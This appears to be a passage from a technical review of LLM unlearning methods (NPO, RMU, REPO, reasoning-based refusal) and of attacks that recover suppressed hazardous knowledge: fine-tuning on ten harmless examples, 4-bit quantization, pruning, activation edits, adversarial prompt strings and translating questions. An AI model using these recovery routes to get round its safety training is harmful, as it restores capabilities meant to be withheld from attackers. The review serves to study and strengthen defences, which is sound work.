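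Zhang and colleagues proposed a small change that makes the push fade once an answer has become unlikely. They took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer, which leaves only examples of what the model should not write. With r as the new probability of a forget-set answer divided by its old probability, the loss of negative preference optimisation (NPO) is

L = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

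Each update is then the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β). For β = 1, the weight is 2r/(1 + r), and the table shows values for one answer as it becomes less likely.

| Ratio r | Gradient-ascent loss, change from start | Gradient-ascent weight | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

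Gradient ascent and NPO start with the same update. When an answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, NPO's update is 18% as strong as gradient ascent's, and at a hundredth it is 2% as strong. Answers the model has already lost therefore have almost no effect on training, and the remaining updates mostly affect answers it can still give. The NPO loss also cannot fall below zero, while the gradient-ascent loss falls by another 2.30 with each tenfold drop in probability, without limit. As β approaches zero, the two methods become the same.

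Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-class model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while negative preference optimization (NPO) moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Each tenfold increase in updates therefore multiplies the distance by ten under gradient ascent but adds only a roughly constant amount under NPO.

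The NPO paper scored forgetting on TOFU by comparing each model with one that had never learnt the chosen authors. A method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. With 20 authors to forget, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general performance. After the researchers retuned the balance between the NPO and retain terms, it also passed with 100 and 180 authors. Surprisingly, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 also improved the forgetting score, though the score had dropped again by 5. The researchers conjecture that the retain term preserves the shape of a sentence while NPO removes the fact inside it, so the model answers fluently but wrongly. Such an answer is harmless when it concerns an invented author's birthplace, but it may well be worse than gibberish when a nurse asks about a pathogen.

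TOFU is also an easy test, because the model learned its facts in a short round of fine-tuning just beforehand. Knowledge from the original training run, which may have appeared in thousands of different documents, is probably harder to remove cleanly. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NPO was applied to dangerous biology, the readability of the model's answers to general-knowledge questions fell from 5.5 to 1.7 out of 10. This may overstate the problem, since researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but NPO's stability on TOFU clearly did not carry over by itself.

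### The WMDP questions

The biology questions in that experiment come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which most later work on dangerous capabilities uses. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and cost over $200,000 to produce. About 1,270 questions concern biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry.

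WMDP uses proxy questions because a public list of truly dangerous ones would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The harmless level includes facts a model should keep, such as that ransomware is a kind of malware. The dangerous level includes knowledge such as how to attack a power grid. WMDP covers the middle level, which consists of precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). The hope is that a model without the middle level cannot get to the dangerous one.

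The questions follow the steps an attacker would have to take. The biology part includes the history of bioweapons, research that makes pathogens more transmissible, and methods for rebuilding viruses from genetic sequences. The cyber part runs from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a hacked machine. It puts most weight on finding flaws and writing exploits, which is often the hardest stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question and removed any they considered sensitive.

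A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### RMU

Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets the model's internal activity rather than its answers. A language model processes text in layers. For each fragment of text, a layer receives a long list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it, and passes the result on. RMU trains one layer to pass on a meaningless list whenever the text is about the forbidden subject.

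Before training, the developer draws a random direction u (a list of numbers of total length 1) and keeps it fixed throughout. Multiplying it by a constant c gives the target, c·u. The forget loss measures how far the layer's activity on dangerous text is from that target:

L_forget = average over fragments of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

Here h_new is the activity of the model in training. The retain loss measures how far the activity on harmless text has moved from h_old, the activity of an untouched copy of the model:

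L_retain = average over fragments of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets the balance.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per fragment instead of thousands, and the target c·u was (8, 6). If a sentence about a virus produces the activity (3, −1), its forget loss is (3 − 8)² + (−1 − 6)² = 74, and training moves the activity towards (8, 6). The activity for every other dangerous sentence moves towards the same point, so the later layers can no longer distinguish them. The target is also unusually large, and Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing large activity from earlier layers. A sentence about football starts with a retain loss of zero, and training keeps it near zero.

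RMU takes little compute because it updates only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. For the forget set, Li and colleagues used passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and biology papers that WMDP questions were based on, but not the questions themselves. For the retain set, they used Wikipedia articles. They tested RMU on three open-weight models and compared it with three earlier unlearning methods on the smallest. In the table, MMLU is a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench scores conversation. Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests.

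| Model | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 | 63.7 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 39.5 | 59.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 39.3 | 43.8 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 35.0 | 50.2 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| with RMU | 28.2 | 31.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 29.0 | 30.7 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
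| with RMU | 30.8 | 34.0 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU removed between 79% and 89% of each model's advantage over guessing on WMDP and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. The earlier methods removed less of that advantage and lowered MMLU scores much more. The cyber results are less impressive than they look because the models had little cyber ability to remove. Zephyr-7B began only 19 points above chance on the cyber questions. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether RMU could remove exploit writing from a model that is very good at it.

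The small loss on MMLU is also an average over many subjects, most of them far from biology or computing. RMU left scores on college biology and college computer science largely intact, but scores on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget set, fell steeply. The retain set was Wikipedia, so the training did nothing specific to preserve introductory virology. Li and colleagues had assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the forget set restored some of the removed knowledge. A developer who uses RMU therefore has to accept some loss of related knowledge to remove the dangerous knowledge thoroughly.

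Three further checks suggested that the knowledge was hard to recover. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct option from the model's internal activity, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. On 122 biology questions kept private as too sensitive, accuracy fell about as far as on the public ones. They also ran an automated search, on only one prompt from each field, for strings of characters that make a model answer when added to the prompt. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours of computing. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes three layers, may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it. They designed it for closed models whose developers can apply it just before serving.

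### Concept erasure

RMU moves a model's internal activity on dangerous text toward an arbitrary point. Concept erasure has the more exact goal of making it impossible to tell from the internal activity whether a certain attribute is present. If the activity no longer carries that information, later layers can't act on it. Earlier researchers did this for attributes such as gender.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues applied the idea to toxic language in a method called REPO. Their training data pair each prompt with a harmless continuation and a toxic one. They attach a small classifier to the model's last layer and train it to guess, fragment by fragment, which continuation it is looking at. Meanwhile they train the model to make the classifier fail. The model's loss is

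L = α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_class

L_class is the classifier's error, which the model is trained to increase. L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless continuations have moved from the original's, and keeps the model from increasing the classifier's error by turning all its activity into noise. The next-fragment probabilities depend directly on the last layer's activity, so if toxic and harmless continuations produce the same activity there, the model should continue both in the same harmless way.

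On GPT-2 Small, an automated tool rated the toxicity of the model's continuations at 0.096 after REPO, compared with 0.139 after NPO, 0.151 after DPO and 0.153 after RMU. This is a clear improvement, but the largest model in the experiments had only about 2 billion parameters, and toxicity is a manner of writing rather than an ability. REPO also needs a harmless counterpart for each dangerous text. This is easy to write for an insult, because the same thought can be expressed politely. The nearest harmless counterpart to a working exploit might be a patch for the same flaw, and someone who can write the patch understands most of what the exploit requires.

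### Training a model to recognise the topic

A model may forget the sentences in its forget set but still answer the same question when it is worded differently, or it may forget far too much. In one case, Liao and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain term to make a model forget dangerous biology. The model then responded with an endless row of slashes and asterisks to both a question about a virus protein and a question about the year the State of Israel was established.

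Liao and colleagues attribute this to the forget set, which contains examples of a topic but does not define the topic's limits. In their method, targeted reasoning unlearning, a second model, DeepSeek's reasoning model, defines them. For each item in the forget set, it writes an explanation of why the request falls within the forbidden topic, followed by a polite refusal and an offer of something else. The model in training learns to respond to the request with both the reasoning and the refusal. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that learning new responses does not remove old knowledge, so they add gradient ascent with a retain term to the same loss.

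Removing the reasoning and training on refusals alone raised the score for unlearning from about 7 to about 9 out of 10, but lowered the score for retained ability from above 4 to below 3, because the model refused too broadly. Removing the refusals as well, which left only gradient ascent with its retain term, made the model collapse. The full method lost less than half a point when the questions were translated into Spanish and Russian. How broadly the developer defines the topic matters a great deal. Widening it from the profiles of certain authors to "personal information" made the model refuse questions that merely hinted at anything personal.

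The scores need careful reading because the DeepSeek model that judged the answers also wrote the training examples. The unlearning score also rewards clear, helpful refusals, so a model that has lost the knowledge but answers incoherently does badly. RMU scored only 1.9, compared with 7.0 for the reasoning method, but this gap reflects how the models answered more than how much knowledge remained in their weights. The judge's scores for general-knowledge answers after unlearning biology are even stranger.

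| Method | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 |
| Reasoning | 7.13 | 2.56 | 2.88 |

RMU appears to have improved the model on every measure, and nothing in the method would explain that. Liao and colleagues report an overall loss of 3.9% on WMDP from their own method, but in the biology experiment the average loss is small because a large gain in readability offsets losses of 26% in specificity and 21% in logic.

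Yang and colleagues look for the boundary inside the model instead. Before choosing a fragment, a model gives every possible fragment a score z, and they combine the scores into a single number called the free energy:

E = −T · log Σ exp(z/T)

where T is a temperature setting. With T = 1 and three possible fragments, scores of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −8.0, while scores of 1, 1 and 1 give about −2.1. In their interpretation, low energy means that the model has a confident answer, and high energy means it is choosing almost at random. They fine-tune the model so that forgotten topics have high energy and retained ones low energy. When someone asks a question, a threshold on the energy triggers a refusal, so the user doesn't get gibberish.

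The measure is imperfect, because three equal scores of 8 would give an energy of −9.1 even though the model had no preference. The refusal step is a check at answer time, like a filter, so someone who runs the model on their own computer could leave it out. Protection would then depend on whether the first half of the method had removed the knowledge.

### Why exploit writing is harder to mark out

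Li and colleagues could identify a set of papers containing the dangerous biology knowledge they wanted to remove, but nobody has a comparable set for exploit writing. Someone who writes an exploit reads unfamiliar code, works out how the program arranges its memory, notices a missing check, writes a short program and debugs it until it runs. Programmers do each of these things in ordinary work, and a model learns them from ordinary code. Including that code in the forget set makes the model worse at programming. If the set includes only code with a plainly malicious purpose, the model keeps the component skills and may be able to recombine them.

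*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that it is difficult to say what a capability consists of or which training data produced it, and that removing it tends to damage other abilities. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote the WMDP questions. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, but some of these components also have innocent uses, so they asked mainly about the offensive ones.

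Research on unlearning cyber skills in 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with the part of those skills that can be tested with questions. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) introduced the UNCD-Cyber benchmark, which breaks cyberattack knowledge into separate concepts. After gradient ascent or NPO on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, overall accuracy fell as intended, but some of the concepts remained, and those may be all an attacker needs.

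*AGT^AO* (2026) prints the answers that differently trained versions of Zephyr-7B gave to one WMDP cyber question. The correct answer was that a user's password was longer than 15 characters, which stops Windows from creating an LM hash, an old and weak way of storing passwords.

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | "Hash hash NT LM windows password" |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | "Password length 15." |
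| NPO | "I cannot answer about LM hashes. [Password >15]." |
| NPO with retain term | "System configuration error." |
| The method proposed in *AGT^AO* | A polite refusal that cites system vulnerabilities |

The table covers only one question, so it is weak evidence, but it shows most of the side effects in this section: broken language, a leaked answer, a refusal that gives the answer away in brackets, and an invented error message. The refusal in the last row is the most pleasant to read, but nobody could tell from the output alone whether it came from refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model.

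WMDP's cyber questions test factual knowledge, which a user could restore by pasting a manual into the prompt. A model that scores poorly on them after fine-tuning may therefore still be able to write exploits when given the source code.

### Can anyone cut out dual-use knowledge cleanly?

The password question also illustrates the main objection to unlearning. An administrator checking that accounts are safe needs the same fact as an attacker, so even if unlearning removed only that fact, the model would be less useful to defenders.

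In its developers' tests, RMU lowered MMLU scores by one or two points and preserved college-level biology and computer science, but it caused steep losses in computer security. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a better result in that area. Its method greatly reduced scores on WMDP's offensive cyber questions, with minimal effect on MMLU and on harmless computing questions chosen for their closeness to the forgotten subject. If that result holds for larger models, the losses in computer security were a weakness of RMU rather than an unavoidable effect of suppressing offensive cyber knowledge.

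This is a good answer to the claim that unlearning must ruin everything near its target, but it does not answer the objection, because the tests count a lost answer as damage only if the question was harmless. When a model can no longer answer a question about offensive security, its score improves, even if a security engineer needed the answer. Li and colleagues evidently saw this problem. They left chemistry out of their unlearning because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability, and they accept that unlearning in cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

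Their solution is to keep two versions of the model. Ordinary customers get the unlearned one, while approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, get the original under strict conditions, after the developer has checked who they are and why they want it. A company that publishes weights could do the same by releasing the unlearned version and serving the original itself, but this works only if further training by outsiders doesn't restore the removed capability.

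## How easily does a suppressed capability come back?

Researchers find out whether unlearning lasts by training the unlearned model a little more and measuring how much of its old score returns. The recovery fraction gives the result as a share of what the model lost:

recovery fraction = (score after retraining − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

Suppose a model answers 64% of a set of biology questions correctly, 30% after unlearning and 58% after someone retrains it. Unlearning lowered its score by 34 points and retraining restored 28 of them, so the recovery fraction is 28/34, or 82%.

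The fraction means little if unlearning removed only a few points, because a few lucky guesses can then change it a lot. It also doesn't show whether retraining restored an old ability or taught a new one, since a model trained on the answers to a test will do well on that test in either case.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate relearning from new learning. They start from a strict idea of erasure. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained the same model in that world. The two models' weights would differ slightly. If unlearning then truly erased the founding date from both, nobody could tell from the weights which model came from which world.

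Nobody can run that test directly, so Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, unlearn all of them. In each run, they then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The retraining can't have taught the model the answers to those 157, so if it gets better at them, the answers must still have been in its weights.

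Researchers tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, keeping each method mild enough that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. For facts from the model's original training, including WMDP questions, retraining on some of the facts restored accuracy on the held-out ones to near its original level, whichever of the three methods had been used.

Deeb and Roger report a "recovery rate" of at least 88%. This is the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining, so unlike the recovery fraction, it also counts points that the model never lost. In the invented example, if the original model still scored 64% after retraining, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56% and a recovery fraction of about 77%. A model that recovered nothing would still have a rate of 47%.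 The result is bad for unlearning by either measure, though somewhat less bad than the 88% suggests.

The experiment depends on the facts being independent, so the researchers checked this with invented people and random birth years. They trained a model that had never seen these people on some of the birth years, and it got at most 31% of the others right, compared with about 25% for guessing. They also built a model in which they knew the knowledge had survived unlearning. They taught it the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The recovery fraction was therefore only 76% even though all the knowledge was still there, so this kind of test can underestimate what remains.

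Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, yet retraining still recovered much of what RMU had hidden. The need to protect the model's other abilities therefore does not seem to be the only reason the methods failed.

When the model had learnt the birthdays in ordinary fine-tuning just before the unlearning, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, not far from what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use freshly taught facts, make unlearning look more durable than it is. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of such facts.

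The design also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability it can't test, because practising one part of a skill improves the other parts too. So the design gives strong evidence about knowledge of pathogens, for example, but much weaker evidence about the ability to write exploits.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. (This is a different Xiao from the one who wrote about the densing law.) The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts when they used RMU, along with recovery fractions calculated from their scores.

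| Facts | Original | After RMU | After retraining | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% |

The biology figure is lower than one would expect from the earlier work. But RMU also damaged the model far more here than in its developers' own tests. The MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 45.5 in the biology run, so some of the missing points may reflect general damage rather than erased biology knowledge. Xiao and colleagues were comparing RMU with their own method, so they had less reason to tune RMU well.

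### Ten harmless examples

Deeb and Roger's attacker has hundreds of facts from the forbidden subject. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, gave their attacker much less. To test whether unlearning is more durable than refusal training, they compared the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions they trained themselves. One used NPO with a retain term, and the other used DPO to train the model to refuse. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model couldn't score low just by refusing.

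They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set. The original model had scored 64.4 on the WMDP biology questions.

| Method | After removal | After ten examples | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |
| DPO (refusals) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |

After fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the forbidden knowledge, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, so it must already have known those answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully.

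The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues call "unrelated" can be somewhat related to the removed knowledge. A retain set for dangerous biology can include general biology, which Li and colleagues had already found to restore some of that knowledge. This makes the safety problem worse, because someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model to help with ordinary biology coursework might bring back the dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

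It is also surprising that RMU was the easiest method to reverse, since it changes the model's internal activity, while refusal training mainly changes its replies. NPO was the hardest to reverse, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in it, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1.

The researchers also recovered knowledge without retraining the model. In one experiment, they compared the model's internal activity before and after unlearning and cancelled the difference while the model ran. In another, they pruned the small group of weights that seemed to be suppressing the answers. In a third, they left the model unchanged and used an automated search to find text that brought the answer back when placed before a question. The table gives the recovery fraction for each experiment.

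| Intervention | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the change in internal activity | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Pruning | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Adding a string to the prompt | 70% | 47% | 58% |

For RMU, the pruning removed only 0.9% of the weights. The result in the last row overturns one of the reassuring results for RMU. Li and colleagues had searched for such strings without success, but Łucki and colleagues found them by adapting the search to how RMU works.

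These are multiple-choice scores from one 7-billion-parameter model, and they overstate how much practical help an attacker would get. With a suitable string, the RMU model could again hold a conversation about WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Łucki and colleagues focused on biology because unlearning had removed too little cyber knowledge to give stable results there.

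Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues claimed in 2026 that REPO, their method for erasing toxic language, stops models from relearning it. When they retrained their models on 1,000 harmless examples from the retain set, at most about 5% of the toxicity that REPO had removed came back. When they instead used ten toxic examples from the forget set, between 15% and 32% came back, depending on the model and the test. On one of the models, GPT-2 Medium, the figures for NPO, another erasure method, were 43% and 52%.

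REPO therefore slows relearning more than it prevents it, at least when the attacker has the right kind of data. Ten examples is also very few, and an attacker could use more. The largest models tested had about 2 billion parameters, and toxicity is a way of writing that a model can pick up from a few samples. The experiment shows that a method can block the easiest form of retraining on harmless data, but it is weak evidence about whether knowledge of pathogens would stay hidden in a large model.

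### Rounding brings knowledge back

People who run a model on their own computers often round its weights to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this rounding alone can undo unlearning. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but had 83% of it after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

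Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a fixed step. For a group of weights w and N bits, the step is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If weights are quantized to 4 bits and the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.8/8 = 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. Both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. At 8 bits the step is about 0.006, and the two values round to different numbers. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise explains that a change survives only if it moves the weight into a different interval, and that most unlearning changes are too small to do so.

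The weight changes are small because developers want to protect what else the model can do. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the peak rate in MUSE, the benchmark they used, is about a thirtieth of the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. A higher rate makes the changes survive rounding but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

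The experiment is strong evidence for the texts it used, but it didn't involve dangerous capabilities, and it measured knowledge largely by how closely the model's words matched the original text. The effect also varies greatly between methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the 4-bit test on the same news and books, with two measures of memorised text for each. Rounding raised all four scores for NPO with a retain term, by up to 49 points. It lowered all four for RMU, by between 3 and 11 points, so it restored nothing there. Gradient ascent without a retain term stayed at zero, probably because it had ruined the model.

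*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested models whose unlearning was in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main weights stay fixed. Four of the methods tested had made the model forget invented authors. Simulated 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on questions about those authors from 0.8% to 15% for one method and from 2.8% to 26% for another. Khan and Sohel describe the first as a nineteenfold recovery, but the ratio is large mainly because the starting accuracy was so low. If the original model scored about 60%, as the models that failed to forget did, rounding restored between 7% and 41% of the lost accuracy across the four methods.

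The study found no such effect when the adapter was merged into the main weights before rounding. Its 8-bit results are hard to believe, because accuracy on the forgotten authors is exactly zero for every method, including NPO, which had left it at 64% at full precision.

For dangerous knowledge, *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning of WMDP material survived rounding to both 4 and 8 bits, though rounding to 4 bits somewhat reduced the model's general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) likewise reports less recovery under two common 4-bit schemes. In both papers, the researchers tested their own methods. Still, rounding looks easier to deal with than retraining, since a developer can check the few standard formats before release but can't check every dataset someone might train on.

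### Why small changes are easy to reverse

The experiments fit the "wrapper" explanation that Jain and colleagues gave for fine-tuning in general. The original training stored the knowledge across billions of weights, and a short round of fine-tuning would have to change many of them to destroy it. Training can lower the loss much more easily by changing the model at a few points so that the knowledge no longer affects the answer. Pruning under 1% of the weights could then restore most of the knowledge, and rounding the weights could undo the change entirely.

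It would also explain why a few examples help with questions they don't cover. RMU shifts the activity for every dangerous sentence towards the same point, so training that undoes this shift for one sentence tends to undo it for the others. REPO's partial resistance also fits this explanation, since Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO changes the weights more than the less resistant methods do.

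Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in more detail. A layer's activity for one fragment of text is a list of thousands of numbers, and across many fragments these lists vary much more in some directions than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation on forget-set text, and many minor components accounted for the rest. The dominant components roughly represent what many texts on a subject have in common, while the minor ones represent what is particular to each text.

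Gradient ascent and the other unlearning methods that Xiao and colleagues examined mostly changed the dominant components. They then retrained the model and measured how far the activity along each component moved back towards its original value, using the same formula as the recovery fraction but with activity in place of test scores. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components, and it reversed much less along the minor ones.

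They also derive a formula for this. If σ² is the variation along a component and T the number of retraining steps, the share of the change that retraining reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where c is a constant. Take a dominant component with 100 times the variation of a minor one. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed about 3% along the minor one, and bringing the minor one to 95% would take 100 times as many steps. Unlearning, in other words, puts most of its effect where an attacker can undo it fastest.

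The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to training, which is only approximately true. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues provides better evidence. They kept the unlearning loss away from the dominant components in one model, and away from the same number of middling or randomly chosen directions in two others. After retraining, the first model scored 31.6 on the held-out cyber questions and the others 36.9 and 37.6, so the choice of directions does matter. But all three models also had a second defence. When Xiao and colleagues added the same change to plain RMU, the score after retraining fell only from 54.6 to 53.9. The choice of components is probably one of several causes of the weakness.

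### Does removal work for closed models?

Most of these experiments require the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. A defender of unlearning can therefore argue that it may work well for closed models even if it fails for open-weight ones. Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models. The table lists the ways an ability can return and the access each one requires.

| Route | Access needed | Available to a closed model's customers? |
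|---|---|---|
| Targeted retraining, on the removed subject | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Harmless retraining | The same | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Changing the weights or internal activity directly | The weights | No |
| Compression | The weights | No, but the developer may compress the model itself |
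| Prompting | Ordinary use; Łucki and colleagues' search for strings also used the weights | Yes |
| Documents or web search that supply the missing facts | Room in the prompt, or a search tool | Yes |

The reply is right about direct changes to the weights, and about retraining if the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning. If the developer does offer it, retraining on harmless data is a particular problem, because the developer can screen customers' training data for dangerous material but would have no reason to refuse ten examples of ordinary biology. It would have to test the fine-tuned model instead.

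Compression can also restore a suppressed capability without the developer intending it. Khan and Sohel describe a regulator that examines a model at full precision while the company serves a 4-bit version to the public. For the purposes of unlearning, these are two different models, so the test has to cover the one customers use.

How much prompting can recover is less clear. Łucki and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who used prompts alone to recover moderate amounts of knowledge from models unlearned with RMU and another method. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people broke RMU with handwritten attacks, although it had resisted many automated ones. Sometimes translating the question is enough. When Liao and colleagues questioned a model that had unlearned dangerous biology with NPO, it answered a question in English with nonsense but revealed the knowledge when they asked the same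 question in Spanish.

For a closed model, unlearning also has to do something that refusals do not, since refusal training is cheaper and does less harm to defenders. In the experiment with added strings, the strings recovered 58% of the hidden score from the refusal-trained model, 70% from the RMU model and 47% from the NPO model. NPO reduced general ability less than refusal training did, though more than RMU did. This was one experiment on a small model, and the researchers needed the weights to find the strings, but it gives a developer little reason to expect RMU to withstand a determined user where refusals would fail.

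Documents and web search are the hardest route to close. A model that has lost a fact can read it again, and Jin and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest that models keep the ability to use a supplied passage long after they lose the facts. Unlearning therefore can't help much unless the missing facts are hard to find or the user doesn't know what to look for.

Shankar and colleagues take a stricter view than the reply. They divide attackers into those who can only send requests, those who also know how the developer built or altered the model, and those who have the weights. Because all three groups may want dangerous knowledge, Shankar and colleagues require the model to truly forget it. That standard makes sense for open-weight models and for closed ones whose weights might leak. It seems too strict for a closed model with good security and no fine-tuning service, since suppression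 could still stop casual users if the developer also has filters for persistent ones.

### What would recovery cost?

Enough training can teach almost any model almost anything, so a recovery fraction of 100% does not necessarily mean complete failure. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning cannot be prevented altogether, but they object to how quickly it happens, which is out of proportion to the amount of data used. Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require erasing information, and that making it hard to access may be enough.

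Deeb and Roger criticise earlier tests that counted the steps or examples a model needed to relearn something. Those tests had no reliable baseline, so it was unclear whether a thousand examples, for instance, was a lot or a little. One natural baseline is the effort it would take to teach the same thing to a similar model that never knew it. If an unlearned model needs just as much effort, then unlearning has worked as well as leaving the material out of the original training would have, even if the recovery fraction eventually reaches 100%.

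An attacker, though, doesn't have to use this model at all, and will take whichever route is cheaper:

cost to the attacker = the smaller of (cost of recovering the ability, cost of getting it elsewhere)

Suppose an attacker could get an equivalent ability elsewhere for $50,000, by hiring someone or training another model. If recovering the suppressed capability costs $200, unlearning makes the attacker spend only $200. A method that raises the recovery cost to $20,000 is a real improvement, though both methods might show a final recovery fraction of 90%. Raising the cost from $50,000 to $1 million adds no protection, because the attacker can get the ability elsewhere for $50,000.

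This is a fairer measure than the recovery fraction because it doesn't mark a method down for failing to do the impossible, or give it credit for suppressing something that is freely available. It is also harder to apply. Money isn't the only obstacle, since some attackers lack the skill to retrain a model, and someone who restores a capability by accident spends nothing extra. None of the experiments above estimated what it would take to get the capability elsewhere.

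The difficulty of getting a removed ability elsewhere also depends on the ability and the date. Exploit writing becomes easier to get whenever a more capable open-weight model appears, and AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months. A developer that removes cyber skills from a model can therefore expect the removal to lose much of its value within a year, however well it resists retraining. An ability could stay hard to get for much longer if no public model and few people have the knowledge, as may be true of some work on pathogens. In that case, a developer has more to gain from making the ability difficult to recover.

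## Can removal be made to last?

Low-effort attacks work because unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and mostly changes how the model uses it. Researchers have tried to make the knowledge harder to recover by training the model against such attacks, copying its behaviour into new weights, keeping dangerous text out of training, and confining what the model learns from dangerous text to weights they can delete.

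### Training against the attacker

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tampering attack resistance (TAR), in which the developer repeatedly plays the attacker during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text, measures how much ability comes back, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. If A(θ) stands for the weights an attacker gets by fine-tuning the weights θ, the loss in simplified form is

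L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(A(θ))

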